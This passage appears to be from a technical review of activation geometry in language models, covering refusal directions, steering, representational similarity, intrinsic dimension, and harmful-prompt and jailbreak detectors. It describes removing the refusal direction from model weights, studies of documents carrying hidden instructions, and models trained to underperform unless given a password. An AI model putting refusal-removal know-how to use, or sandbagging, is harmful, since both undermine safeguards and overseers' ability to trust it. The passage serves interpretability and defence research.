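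They computed a mean-difference direction for each category in Gemma 2 9B, using the activations just before the model's reply to 32 prompts that called for refusal and 32 harmless ones. They then compared every pair of directions by cosine. The directions for hate speech and crime were almost the same (0.92), and those for ambiguous requests and missing abilities were also close (0.80). The directions for general harmful requests and incomplete requests had a cosine of only 0.13.

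A clustering algorithm divided the directions into two groups, the seven content categories and the four task categories. Differences between datasets don't fully explain this split, because CoCoNot supplied all four task categories and also a set of harmful requests, which the algorithm placed with the other harmful content. Sampling noise doesn't explain the differences between directions either, since directions from repeated samples of a single category had an average cosine similarity of 0.97 or more.

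The typical cosines of 0.4 to 0.6, which Joad and colleagues treat as a sign that the directions are distinct, are harder to interpret. Ten of the eleven directions subtract harmless prompts drawn from the same pool, which makes them more alike. If the average activations for two categories and for the harmless prompts are all equally far apart, they form an equilateral triangle. The two directions that start from the harmless corner then meet at 60 degrees, which is a cosine of 0.5. Unrelated categories would therefore give roughly 0.5 for these ten directions, and only values well above that, such as 0.92, suggest a special resemblance.

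Like directions from an ordinary contrast set, these directions also mix refusal with the content of the request. Even the category labelled "over-refusal" does this, because it contrasts dangerous requests with harmless ones that resemble them. Joad and colleagues separately compared harmless prompts that the model refused with harmless prompts that it answered. The resulting direction was nearly perpendicular to the main direction for harmful requests, with an average cosine of 0.10. They concluded that the main direction reflects the contrast between harmful and harmless prompts and is not a general axis of refusal.

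Full RSA would build a dissimilarity matrix from the model's responses to individual prompts, whereas this analysis compares eleven average directions. The 352 prompts that called for refusal would give 61,776 distances instead of 55 cosines. Averaging hides the spread within a category, so a category that contains two quite different groups of prompts looks like a single point between them. The analysis also omits the second step of RSA, which is to correlate the table with another one. The cosines come only from Gemma, although the other experiments also used a Llama and a Qwen model. Computing the same 55 cosines in Llama and correlating the two sets would show whether the grouping is particular to Gemma.

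The grouping might also depend on the layer, since the cosines between directions may differ from one layer to another. Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros (2026), in *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models*, computed a direction for self-harm at every layer of four small models. Directions from adjacent layers were similar, with average cosines between 0.76 and 0.92, but the average cosines between directions from the first and last thirds of a network were only 0.14 to 0.38.

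### Steering along the eleven directions

Although the directions differ, steering along any of them has nearly the same effect on whether the model refuses. Joad and colleagues tested this on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. At the highest strength they used on Gemma, all eleven directions made the model refuse at least 92% of the harmful prompts and 93% of the harmless ones. That agreement says little, because any direction that makes a model refuse almost everything will give the same result. Intermediate strengths are more informative:

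| Direction | Strength | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treating the model as a person | 30 | 95% | 38% |
| Treating the model as a person | 60 | 100% | 66% |
| Help with crimes | 30 | 98% | 66% |
| Help with crimes | 60 | 100% | 100% |

The two directions have different effects at equal strength, but doubling the strength of the weaker one gives almost the same pair of refusal rates as the stronger one. This could happen if later layers compute a single weighted sum and some directions align with it better than others. Such a sum could also explain the refusal cones. The exact rates deserve some caution because the model refused only 20–29% of the harmless prompts at strength 10, although Joad and colleagues had chosen a test set half of which the unsteered model refused.

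Removing the directions gave a different result. On Gemma, removing any one of the eleven single-category directions stopped at most 14% of the refusals in a mixed set of prompts. Removing a direction built from short, clearly refused questions from all the categories stopped 79% on average. Removing a single-category direction could have a larger effect on Qwen, where removing the one built from CoCoNot's harmful requests stopped 60%.

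One possible explanation for this asymmetry is geometric. Suppose refusal depends on a weighted sum of an activation's components, and a direction has a cosine of 0.5 with the weight vector. Adding this direction at twice the strength changes the sum as much as adding a perfectly aligned one. But removing it from an activation that lies along the weight vector lowers the sum by only a quarter (0.5 squared). Many directions can therefore induce refusal while few can suppress it, so similar steering results are weak evidence that two directions represent the same thing.

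The directions also affect the reasons the model gives for refusing. Steering Gemma along the direction for requests that treat it as a person produced refusals that cited its limitations, such as having no body, in all 25 test cases, even though the prompts were harmful. Most directions from the content categories produced refusals that cited safety or ethics. The pattern was weaker on Llama and Qwen, which most often cited safety even when steered along the direction for requests that treat the model as a person.

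These differences in style could come from the topics of the prompts. Joad and colleagues found that every category covered many topics. They also rewrote prompts to keep the topic but invite another kind of refusal. When they rewrote harmful requests as requests for abilities the model lacks, refusals citing a limitation rose from 6 to 26 out of 50. Two other rewritings of harmful requests had no such effect, and the three that turned task requests into harmful ones added only 4 to 7 safety refusals. They conclude that the directions mainly track the reason for refusing, but only one of the six rewritings strongly supports this. The test also does not control for wording or length, and incomplete requests probably differ from others in both.

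### Refusing for lack of knowledge

In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) controlled the wording much more tightly by writing prompts in matched groups of four. One group contains a request for the phone number of a fictional character, which the model can't know, and another for that of a named neighbour, which it shouldn't give out. The two matching controls are requests for the numbers of the Library of Congress and the building's management office. They tested three chat models and a version of each with extra training in both kinds of refusal. They kept only the 213 groups in which all six models refused the first two requests and answered both controls.

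The two refused prompts may have similar representations because they share a template. To test this, Son and colleagues compared their similarity with that of the two control prompts, which also share the template. In Llama, the cosine similarity was 0.90 for the refused prompts and 0.94 for the controls, and the controls were the more similar pair at every layer of every model. They take this to rule out the template as the explanation, but it shows only that refused prompts are no more alike than answered ones. The template could account for the high similarity of both pairs.

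Their stronger evidence comes from subtracting the activation for each control from the activation for its refused counterpart, which largely cancels the template, and averaging the differences for each kind of refusal. At the layer where the two resulting directions were most similar, their cosine was between 0.70 and 0.79 in all six models. Because each kind of refusal has its own controls, this figure doesn't have the inflated baseline that affects the eleven directions of Joad and colleagues. Two newer models, Qwen 3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B, gave 0.78 and 0.72. A separate set of 125 matched examples gave 0.76 on Qwen 3.5.

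Son and colleagues also report that 0.92 to 0.95 of each direction's length lies along the line midway between the two. This fraction equals $\sqrt{(1+c)/2}$, where $c$ is the cosine between the directions, so it isn't further evidence. It would be 0.71 even for perpendicular directions.

The two directions may agree partly for reasons unrelated to refusal. For both kinds of refusal, the instructions for generating controls favoured public institutions and official processes. In the phone number example, both controls have an institution where the refused prompt has a person. If many of the 213 groups share this pattern, the two directions will partly represent the difference between people and institutions. Steering with either direction made the models more likely to refuse the controls, although the effect was small on Gemma, which suggests that the directions do affect refusal.

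Training a probe on one kind of refusal and testing it on the other can show whether the same features separate both kinds from their controls. Probes trained on safety refusals classified 80–86% of the knowledge cases correctly, but those trained on knowledge refusals classified only 58–63% of the safety cases correctly, where chance is 50%. Son and colleagues infer that safety refusal relies more on the shared component. The gap may also arise because the knowledge cases are easier to classify. Probes trained and tested on knowledge refusals reached about 95% accuracy, against 82–86% for safety refusals. A probe may separate fictional names from real ones so easily that it doesn't use the shared component. Accuracy also depends on the probe's threshold, so a probe that ranks the safety cases well could still misclassify many of them, a problem AUROC would avoid.

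Son and colleagues describe refusal as a process in which the model first commits to refusing and only later specifies the reason. They defined a direction specific to knowledge refusals at the last layer and found that the two kinds of refusal separated along it only in the final layers. At the last layer, the common direction corresponded to words such as "sorry", while the difference between the two kinds separated words such as "presently" from words such as "illegal" and "privacy". However, the late separation could be partly an effect of scale, because activations grow with depth and the researchers didn't correct these projections for that growth.

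### The full method in language models

Researchers seem to have rarely applied full RSA to safety concepts. The nearest example is a study of cognitive biases, which are systematic errors of judgement rather than social prejudices. In *Cognitive Alignment Deciphered*, Zhou (2026) gave people and three Chinese language models a questionnaire on 58 of these biases, built similarity matrices from the answers, and reported that the models' patterns were more fragmented and less variable than the people's. But the paper doesn't report a correlation between the human and model matrices, which would measure how well they match. It also uses questionnaire answers rather than activations, so it can't establish how a model represents anything internally.

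The complete procedure does work on other subjects. In *From Associations to Activations*, Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) asked eight models which words in a list were most closely related to a given word, and used the answers to build a table of similarities among 5,000 nouns. They correlated this table with the similarities among the models' activations for the same nouns. The answers matched the activations better when the models chose from a list than when they produced associations freely. A similar study of harm could ask a model which of several requests are most alike and test whether its judgements match its activations.

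RSA could also help explain why different models fail in similar ways. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2026) found that models with more similar representations of harmless prompts tended to share vulnerabilities.

### How matching tables can mislead

Two tables can match for reasons unrelated to the concept under study. Suppose the four prompts in the invented example were 12, 10, 20 and 35 words long. The differences in length between pairs of prompts would then be 2, 8, 10, 15, 23 and 25 words, which ranks the pairs in the same order as the distances in model A. Two models that represented only length would match each other, and model A, perfectly. Topic and wording can also produce a match. A match between models on an ordinary set of harmful and harmless prompts is therefore poor evidence that they share a concept of harm.

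To check for this with RSA, a researcher can make a table for each possible explanation and see which one correlates best with the activations. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2025), in *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models*, did this for verbal concepts such as "antonym". They presented each concept in two languages and as multiple-choice questions, then made a table for each attribute showing which prompts shared it. One set of vectors, which earlier work had treated as representations of the task, grouped the multiple-choice questions together regardless of concept. A few of the model's attention heads, the units that make up each attention step, tracked the concept much more consistently. A similar study of refusal could vary the reason for refusing, the topic, the length and the phrasing independently.

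Comparing distances can also miss an important difference between models. In the earlier example, the direction that controls refusal has a variance of only 0.01, while the other directions have a total variance of 8, so the average squared distance between two prompts is about 16. The controlling direction adds only 0.04 to the squared distance between a harmful prompt and a harmless one. A model with this direction and one without it would have almost identical distance tables, yet only the first would refuse. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) demonstrates a related problem in small networks trained to compute two features, one harder than the other. When one feature dominates the representation, RSA can be misleading about which networks do the same task. The paper cites earlier warnings, including one from Dujmović and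 colleagues in 2023, that similar representations need not mean similar computations.

Some of the method's problems in neuroscience don't carry over to language models. Cai, Schuck and colleagues (2019), in *Representational structure or task structure?*, showed that the usual way of estimating brain responses from noisy scans creates spurious structure in the similarity matrix. Researchers can read a language model's activations exactly, so they don't need this estimation step. But those activations tend to point in roughly the same direction whatever the prompt, which makes all cosines high. For this reason, Schiekiera and colleagues subtracted the average activation before computing cosines. Son and colleagues didn't when they compared refused prompts with controls, which may be why every cosine in that comparison was about 0.9 or higher.

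## The shape and local dimension of harmful prompts

Most detectors of harmful requests learn from labelled examples of harm. Some researchers have tried to do without these examples by checking whether an activation lies outside the region that ordinary prompts occupy, or in a region with an unusual shape or number of dimensions. Their measurements must work on curved regions, since prompts need not occupy a flat one.

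### Counting dimensions from nearest neighbours

The *intrinsic dimension* of a cloud of points is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on it. A thread wound through 50 directions of activation space has intrinsic dimension 1, since the distance along the thread locates every point. The participation ratio and other counts based on PCA can overstate the intrinsic dimension of a curved cloud, as they can for the ring of activity in an animal's memory.

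Seen from close up, the thread looks straight, so estimators of intrinsic dimension use only the area around each point. The two-nearest-neighbours method (TwoNN), which Facco, d'Errico and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*, uses the smallest area possible:

1. For each of the $N$ points, find the distance $r_1$ to its nearest neighbour and the distance $r_2$ to its second nearest.
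2. Take the logarithm of the ratio $r_2/r_1$.
3. Divide $N$ by the sum of these logarithms:

$$d = \frac{N}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln\left(r_{2,i}/r_{1,i}\right)}$$

Suppose four points have ratios of 1.2, 1.5, 1.1 and 2.0. The logarithms are 0.182, 0.405, 0.095 and 0.693, which sum to 1.376, so the estimate is 4/1.376, or about 2.9 dimensions.

The formula works because volume grows faster with radius in higher dimensions. If points are evenly scattered, the nearest neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere in the ball that extends to the second nearest. The chance that it is less than half as far away as the second nearest is 1/2 on a line, 1/4 on a surface and 1/1,024 in ten dimensions. In general, the ratio of the second distance to the first exceeds $x$ with probability $x^{-d}$, where $d$ is the dimension. The average logarithm of this ratio is therefore $1/d$, and the formula inverts that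 average to estimate $d$. *Intrinsic Dimension Correlation* (2024) describes the original method, which uses the same probability but fits a straight line to the sorted ratios.

TwoNN assumes that density is even only out to each point's second neighbour, so it tolerates gradual changes in density and gentle curvature. It is more sensitive to noise and to a shortage of points. Yin, Srinivasa and Chang (2024), in *Characterizing Truthfulness in Large Language Model Generations with Local Intrinsic Dimension*, tested it on 1,000 artificial points in 4,096 dimensions. For a sphere with 10 intrinsic dimensions, the estimate was 8.8, but it rose to 14.0 when they added noise. Noise shifts points in every direction, and even a small shift matters a lot over the short distances between neighbours. For a cloud with 20 intrinsic dimensions and no noise, the estimate was only 17.5.

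More data does little to fix such underestimates, because in 20 dimensions, halving the typical distance between neighbours takes $2^{20}$ (about a million) times as many points. Noise is easier to deal with. *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (Denti, Doimo and colleagues, 2021) derives versions of the method that use more distant neighbours. These versions are more robust to noise, and researchers can use them to check whether the estimate changes with distance.

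### Dimension at a single point

*Local intrinsic dimension* is the same idea applied to one point. A single ratio is too erratic, since the four points in the example would have local dimensions of 5.5, 2.5, 10.5 and 1.4. The usual estimate therefore uses the distances $r_1, \dots, r_T$ to a point's $T$ nearest neighbours:

$$d(x) = \left(\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j=1}^{T-1} \ln\frac{r_T}{r_j}\right)^{-1}$$

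In 2024 Yin and colleagues used this measure to predict whether Llama 2's answers were correct. They expected wrong answers to have a higher local dimension because they mix the human-written question with text the model made up. Across four sets of questions, a refined version of the estimate had an average AUROC of 0.746 for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.764 for the 13-billion-parameter model. The best method based on the model's uncertainty averaged 0.694 and 0.736. The researchers measured correctness by overlap with a reference answer, so their results concern mistakes rather than deception.

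The estimates ranged from 6 to 30 depending on how many neighbours and reference answers Yin and colleagues used. Their main results used 500 neighbours, with 2,000 answers per dataset, which is too large a neighbourhood to be considered local. Detection kept improving as the number of neighbours approached the size of the whole dataset. At that point, the formula mostly describes where an answer lies relative to all the others. The score may therefore be a useful detector even if wrong answers don't occupy regions with more dimensions.

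Some later work uses intrinsic dimension in a more limited way. *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) trained a classifier to recognise false answers and used TwoNN only to choose which layer's activations to give it. Dimension tended to peak in the middle layers and then again near the output, where the peak was often higher. Choosing the layer with the highest dimension was unreliable, but choosing the first lasting peak gave optimal or near-optimal layers. *D-Score* (2026) replaces local dimension with a type of rank, computed from the activations at all the tokens of a text.

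Researchers have also applied the original idea to image generators. *Local Intrinsic Dimension Unveils Hallucinations in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports a higher local dimension for malformed images, such as hands with the wrong number of fingers. But Yin and colleagues found that local dimension tended to rise as training on instructions improved a model's answers, whereas *Less is More* (2025) found that a sustained fall in the average local dimension of token representations predicted better performance on new data.

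### Harmful prompts as outliers

Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *The Geometry of Harmful Intent*, applied a simpler geometric test to harmful prompts. The detector needs only 200 ordinary prompts for fitting. It takes their activations at the last token and finds the first principal component, $c$. For any prompt with activation $x$, it then computes the angle

$$\theta(x) = \arccos\left(\frac{x \cdot c}{\lVert x \rVert}\right)$$

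and compares it with a bell curve fitted to the angles of the 200 ordinary prompts. The further the angle lies from the average, in either direction, the more suspicious the prompt.

Llorente-Saguer tested the detector on three versions of each of two small Qwen models: the base model, the version trained to follow instructions, and a version with the refusal direction removed from its weights. The 520 harmful prompts came from the public AdvBench collection. The angles below are averages in radians, with standard deviations in brackets.

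| Model | Version | AUROC, harmful against ordinary | Angle, ordinary | Angle, harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 0.8B | Base | 0.964 | 1.16 (0.27) | 1.81 (0.03) |
| Qwen 3.5 0.8B | Instruction-tuned | 0.950 | 1.18 (0.27) | 1.80 (0.03) |
| Qwen 3.5 0.8B | Refusal removed | 0.952 | 1.18 (0.27) | 1.80 (0.03) |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | Base | 0.959 | 1.82 (0.19) | 1.36 (0.03) |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | Instruction-tuned | 0.942 | 1.76 (0.18) | 1.32 (0.04) |
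| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | Refusal removed | 0.937 | 1.90 (0.25) | 1.30 (0.05) |

The harmful prompts lay further from $c$ than ordinary ones in one family and closer to it in the other, so a detector that detected deviations in only one direction would have failed on one family. Removing refusal made almost no difference, which is further evidence that models represent harm separately from refusal. The detector also distinguished harmful prompts from XSTest, a set of 250 harmless prompts that sound aggressive, such as questions about killing a computer process, with an AUROC of 1.000 on all six models.

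### Compact or diffuse

Llorente-Saguer gives conflicting descriptions of the harmful prompts. In the main text, he describes them as an extraordinarily compact cluster because their angles vary so little, but in an appendix he describes them as so diffuse that they have no compact centre that carries over to new samples. The appendix bases this on a reversed detector, fitted to harmful prompts instead of ordinary ones. New harmful prompts looked less typical of the harmful set than ordinary prompts did, so the detector separated the groups well (AUROC 0.945 to 0.953) only after its score was flipped.

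Both descriptions can be true. Cities on the same line of latitude are at the same angle to the Earth's axis, but they can be on opposite sides of the world. Similarly, harmful prompts can share an angle to $c$ and still be scattered across the hundreds of directions perpendicular to it.

The choice of axis probably exaggerates the contrast. PCA picks the direction along which the fitted prompts vary most, so their angles to it tend to vary widely, while the angles of prompts not used in the fit tend to vary less. Harmful prompts would then look compact when the axis is fitted to ordinary prompts and diffuse when it is fitted to harmful ones, as they did here. Comparing the average distance between prompts within each group would test more directly how spread out each group is.

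### The effect of a full stop

Llorente-Saguer suspected that the harmful angles varied so little because AdvBench prompts share a narrow template. A follow-up a month later, *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026), found that every AdvBench prompt ended in a full stop, while only 0.1% of the ordinary prompts and none of the XSTest prompts had final punctuation to remove. A rule that checks only the final punctuation separates AdvBench from the ordinary prompts with an AUROC above 0.99.

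The first study does not report removing punctuation, and it used the activation at the last token, which for a harmful prompt would have been the full stop. This could explain why the harmful angles hardly varied. It could also explain why the separation from XSTest was perfect even with the smallest reference sets, of 10 to 20 prompts, and at every layer of the Qwen 3.5 models, including the earliest. A model is unlikely to have identified a request as harmful by its first layer.

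In the follow-up, Llorente-Saguer removed the final punctuation and tested 12 small models from four families. An angular score fitted only to ordinary prompts had an AUROC between 0.51 and 0.77, and on seven of the models it did worse than a randomly chosen direction. The replication is inexact, because the new score measured angles from the average ordinary activation instead of from $c$, and combined all the tokens of a prompt instead of using the last one. But the drop in AUROC is large enough to cast serious doubt on the original figures.

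Detection worked much better with labelled examples. A direction fitted to 100 harmful and 100 ordinary prompts had an average AUROC of 0.982, and at least 0.975 when the harmless prompts came from XSTest. At a threshold that flagged 1% of harmless prompts, it caught 80% of the harmful ones, while the angular score caught less than 5%. The similar mean-difference direction lay at about 82 degrees to the first principal component of the ordinary prompts, so an angle measured from that component contains little information about harm.

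The claim about refusal held up better than the detector. Deleting refusal from the models changed the AUROC by at most 0.003 when punctuation was removed and the direction was fitted using labels.

### Curvature and loops

Yung, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *CurvaLID*, combined local dimension with curvature to detect jailbreaks, which they call adversarial prompts. The curvature of a path is the angle it turns through per unit of distance. Yung and colleagues treat a prompt as a path from word to word. For consecutive word vectors $u$ and $v$ with an angle $\theta$ between them, they define

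$$\mathrm{TextCurv} = \frac{\theta}{1/\lVert u \rVert + 1/\lVert v \rVert}$$

Yung and colleagues' curvature measure increases with vector length, whereas in ordinary geometry a longer path with the same turn has less curvature. They justify this by arguing that longer word vectors tend to carry more meaning. The result is closer to a weighted measure of how abruptly meaning changes from one word to the next than to geometric curvature.

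The detector caught about 99% of adversarial prompts. Its vectors come from a small separate network that Yung and colleagues trained to tell several sets of harmless prompts apart. The detector can therefore protect any language model, but its success is evidence about the text of adversarial prompts, not about how a language model represents them. The detector also needs labelled adversarial prompts for training.

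Persistent homology describes the shape of a cloud of points at every scale. The researcher links all points closer than some distance, fills in a triangle wherever three points are all linked, and gradually increases the distance. As the distance grows, separate pieces merge, and loops form and fill in. The method records the distance at which each piece or loop appears and disappears.

In *The Shape of Adversarial Influence*, Fay, García-Redondo and colleagues (2026) applied persistent homology to six models with between 3.8 and 70 billion parameters. They compared clean inputs with inputs that included a document containing hidden instructions. Activations for the inputs with hidden instructions were more spread out and generally formed fewer loops, which lasted longer, though the number of loops showed no consistent trend in the largest model. The researchers found a similar pattern in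 two models that they had trained to underperform unless given a password.

A classifier using these features made no errors, but it classified clouds of 4,096 activations rather than single prompts, and even a slight difference in spacing is easy to detect across thousands of points. The training and test clouds also weren't independent. They must have shared activations, because drawing 64 clouds of each kind without reuse would take about 262,000 clean activations and as many adversarial ones, and the dataset had about 62,000 in total.

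Fay and colleagues also report that ordinary linear classifiers could label single activations almost perfectly. On Mistral 7B, the best was 99.5% accurate at the first layer and 100% at the four later layers tested. They therefore present persistent homology as a way to describe the difference between the groups, not as a better detector. But the adversarial inputs contained a task that the clean ones lacked, so the wider spread may come from the variety of these tasks rather than their hostile purpose.

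One of their results does connect shape with behaviour. They computed how the variance around each activation was distributed across directions. In the middle layers, the variance around attacks that the model followed or ignored was spread over more directions than the variance around clean inputs. Around refused attacks, more of the variance lay along a single direction.

### The choice of harmless prompts

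An AUROC describes how well a score separates two particular sets of prompts, so it depends on the harmless set as much as the harmful one. Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *What Intermediate Layers Know* with a score based on entropy, here a measure of the model's uncertainty about the next token. They converted the activations at a middle-to-late layer into predictions, one for each token of the prompt. They then counted how often the entropy moved from one token to the next in the direction typical of harmful prompts, which was down for Llama and Qwen and up for Gemma.

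They compared three sets of harmful prompts first with two general sets of harmless ones and then with the harmless part of JailbreakBench, whose prompts resemble harmful requests in topic and wording. These include requests to explain the disposal of hazardous medical waste and to write a fictional biography of an identity thief. The average AUROC fell sharply:

| Model | General harmless prompts | Harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones |
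|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.941 | 0.348 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.941 | 0.347 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.759 | 0.436 |

Nikolenko and colleagues attribute the fall to overlap between the two groups and conclude that the score reflects how a prompt is built more than whether it is harmful. But overlap alone would only bring the AUROC down to about 0.5, and these values are lower. The lowest, on Llama, was 0.090, which means the harmless prompt scored as more harmful than the harmful one in 91% of pairs. The score must track some other property that is stronger in these harmless prompts. That property could be prompt length, but the researchers leave a comparison with length and topic for future work. Some labels are also debatable, since the harmless set includes a request for an email asking a user for login credentials.

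The direction that Llorente-Saguer fitted to labelled examples did well on XSTest, but XSTest is an easier test than JailbreakBench. Its prompts share alarming words with harmful requests, while many of JailbreakBench's harmless prompts also share their subject. The follow-up used only JailbreakBench's harmful prompts, so it is unknown whether the labelled direction would also fail on the harmless ones. A stricter test for all of these detectors would use pairs of prompts with the same topic, length and punctuation, only one of which is harmful.

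## Manifold capacity as a measure of separability

Harmful and harmless prompts can be easy to separate along one well-chosen direction and hard to separate along most others. AUROC and probe accuracy measure separation only along the chosen direction. *Manifold capacity*, which neuroscientists developed to study how brains recognise objects, measures how easily classes separate when the direction isn't chosen to separate them. Researchers have applied it to language models that solve logic problems and classify sentences, but apparently not to refusal, deception or harm.

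### From points to clouds

In capacity theory, a manifold is the set of responses belonging to one class, such as all the patterns of neural activity that pictures of dogs produce. The theory began with single points and the perceptron, a model neuron that computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs yes or no depending on the sum's sign. Suppose a researcher scatters $P$ points at random in $N$ dimensions and labels each one yes or no by tossing a coin. A perceptron can reproduce the labels if some flat boundary through the origin separates the yes points from the no points.

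In 1965, Thomas Cover calculated the probability that such a boundary exists. In 50 dimensions, it is about 99% for 80 points, 50% for 100 points and 3% for 120 points. The probability is always 50% at $P = 2N$, and the drop around that point becomes sharper as $N$ grows, so a perceptron has a capacity of two points per dimension.

A useful readout has to give the same answer for every picture of a dog. *Classification and Geometry of General Perceptual Manifolds* (Chung, Lee and Sompolinsky, 2017) therefore replaces each point with a cloud of points. If every cloud shrinks to a single point, the capacity is still 2. If each cloud instead fills an unbounded flat space of $D$ dimensions, the readout has to ignore every direction within each cloud, because otherwise its weighted sum would change sign somewhere inside. The capacity then falls to $2/(1+2D)$, which is about 0.095 classes per dimension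 for $D = 10$. The capacity for real clouds lies between these limits.

This version of the theory deals with very large numbers of classes and dimensions. For data with only a few classes, researchers get a comparable number by taking dimensions away until separation fails:

1. Choose a number of dimensions $n$ and project all the points onto a random $n$-dimensional subspace.
2. Check whether a flat boundary through the origin still separates the classes.
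3. Repeat with many random subspaces to estimate the probability of separation at $n$.
4. Find $N^*$, the value of $n$ at which this probability reaches one half.
5. Divide the number of classes by it to get the capacity, $\alpha = P/N^*$.

With two classes, an $N^*$ of 10 gives a capacity of 0.2, and an $N^*$ of 4 gives 0.5. A high capacity means the classes stay separate even when few dimensions remain. In a neural recording, $N^*$ is roughly the number of neurons a downstream cell would need to sample to tell the classes apart.

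### Radius, dimension and alignment

Early formulas for capacity assumed that the labels were random and that correlations between clouds followed a Gaussian pattern. Biological data often violate both assumptions. *Geometry Linked to Untangling Efficiency Reveals Structure and Computation in Neural Populations* (Chou, Kim and colleagues, 2024) removes both assumptions. Its framework, GLUE, computes capacity directly from the recorded points and the task-relevant labels. On recordings from several species, its estimates matched direct simulation much more closely than those of the earlier formulas.

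GLUE also helps to explain why a capacity is high or low. In any one random projection, only certain points in each class constrain the boundary. These *anchor points* move around the cloud from one projection to the next. Their average position is the *centre* of the class, and their deviations from it are its *axes*. Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, summarise the relationship as

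$$N^* = \frac{P \cdot D}{\Psi\,(1 + R^{-2})}$$

The effective dimension $D$ is the number of directions over which the anchor points vary. The effective radius $R$ is the size of that variation relative to the centre's distance from the origin. Points deep inside a cloud never constrain the boundary, so they don't affect $D$ or $R$, which is why $D$ can differ from the participation ratio of the same cloud. The utility $\Psi$ runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a network compresses its classes more than separation requires.

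For two classes with $R = 1$ and $\Psi = 1$, the formula reduces to $N^* = D$, so reducing the dimension from 10 to 4 raises the capacity from 0.2 to 0.5. Halving the radius while keeping 10 dimensions has the same effect, since $N^* = 20/(1+4) = 4$. A network can make its classes more separable by reducing their dimension or their radius, and capacity alone doesn't show which one changed.

Capacity also depends on how the classes lie relative to one another. Classes are harder to separate if their centres lie in similar directions from the origin. Chou, Kim and colleagues list greater alignment between the axes of different classes as a way to raise capacity, whereas *Two Speeds of Learning* (Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues, 2026) reports that it lowers capacity. For very wide clouds, the argument about flat spaces supports the first view, because a readout has to ignore only ten directions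 if two classes vary along the same ten, but 20 if they vary along different ones. The correlation between one class's centre and another's axes also affects capacity, in a way that *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* (Chou, Le and colleagues, 2025) describes as more complex.

In language models, researchers should subtract the average activation before measuring manifolds, as Schiekiera and colleagues did before computing cosines. Otherwise the manifolds' centres all look aligned and their radii all look small.

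### A pulse of separability during reasoning

Chun, Polo and Chung (2026), in *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used capacity to follow a model through chain-of-thought reasoning, in which it writes out intermediate steps before its answer. They gave their main model, Ministral 3 8B Reasoning, two tasks with 256 items each. In the Boolean task, it evaluated nested logical expressions such as ((True and False) or (True xor True)). Each expression in the main dataset is a tree of 31 operations on five levels, and the result of each operation feeds into the one above. The model got 254 of the 256 final answers right when it reasoned in writing, but only 59% when it had to answer at once, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

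In the eligibility task, a paragraph of ordinary prose gave an applicant's age, income, credit score and savings, along with irrelevant facts. The model had to check four criteria (such as being at least 40), combine them in pairs with AND or OR, and then combine the two results into a decision. It got all 256 decisions right.

Written reasoning varies in length, so the same token position can fall at different stages of two solutions. Chun and colleagues therefore made the model follow a fixed template. In the Boolean task, each operation had a header, a line for its logic and a line for its result. They took activations at the last token of each of these markers, which they called *anchors*. At the colon after "Result", for example, the model has not yet written True or False, so the activation can't simply reflect the written answer. At each anchor, they divided the 256 activations into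 two groups by the correct value of one operation and computed $N^*$ for them.

They didn't have to simulate random projections, because GLUE supplies a formula. If $x_i$ are the activations, and $y_i$ is $+1$ for one group and $-1$ for the other, then

$$N^* = \left\langle \lVert \Pi_{\mathcal{V}}(t) \rVert^2 \right\rangle_{t}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{2}{N^*}$$

Here $\mathcal{V}$ is the cone of all weighted sums of the signed activations $y_i x_i$ with nonnegative weights, and $t$ is a random vector with independent standard normal components. $\Pi_{\mathcal{V}}(t)$ is the point of the cone nearest to $t$, and the angle brackets denote an average over many draws of $t$.

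The formula measures the width of the cone. A random projection destroys the separation if it maps some nonzero vector in the cone to zero, because the signed activations can then cancel out and no boundary has them all on one side. This is more likely with a wider cone, so the data need more dimensions to stay separable. If the cone were a $k$-dimensional subspace, the average would be exactly $k$.

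Chun and colleagues point out that this calculation, unlike a probe, needs no training and has no settings to adjust. However, adding an activation to the sample can widen the cone but never narrow it, so $N^*$ tends to rise with sample size. For 256 unstructured points with random labels, Cover's result gives an $N^*$ of about 128 and a capacity of about 0.016. Capacities are therefore comparable only between samples of the same size.

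In the Boolean task, the capacity for an operation began to rise at layer 20 as the model wrote out the values that the operation depended on. It peaked just before the model wrote the result, then quickly fell. It rose again, less strongly, when the next operation up the tree required that result. Linear probes stayed more than 90% accurate while the model worked through the next two operations, even though capacity had fallen almost to its random baseline by then.

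The same pattern appeared in the eligibility task, and in Qwen 2.5 14B and gpt-oss-20b on the Boolean task. It also held when Ministral wrote its eligibility reasoning in free prose, although the model's accuracy fell to 213 out of 256.

The first peak is weaker evidence of reasoning than it may seem, because the activation just before the result determines whether the next word will be True or False, so the two groups have to differ. Chun and colleagues found that at this token the two groups separate along the same direction for every operation, and this direction presumably encodes the word to be written.

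The second rise is more informative because the model is then about to write the result of a different operation. The rise might still reflect the model restating the earlier values in its logic line, so Chun and colleagues told it to fill that line with asterisks. The capacity for the earlier values rose anyway. The model could still attend to its earlier written results. In the standard version of the task, capacity tended to be higher for earlier results that the model attended to more (a correlation of 0.72 for results that fed directly into the current operation).

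Two estimates of dimension, the participation ratio and the two-nearest-neighbours estimate, stayed near 10 throughout the reasoning. Neither uses labels, so neither shows which values are separable at a given moment. Chun and colleagues argue that the model keeps only a few values separable at a time to save room in the residual stream. The steady dimension is consistent with this but doesn't establish that lack of room is the reason.

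### Retrievable information and usable information

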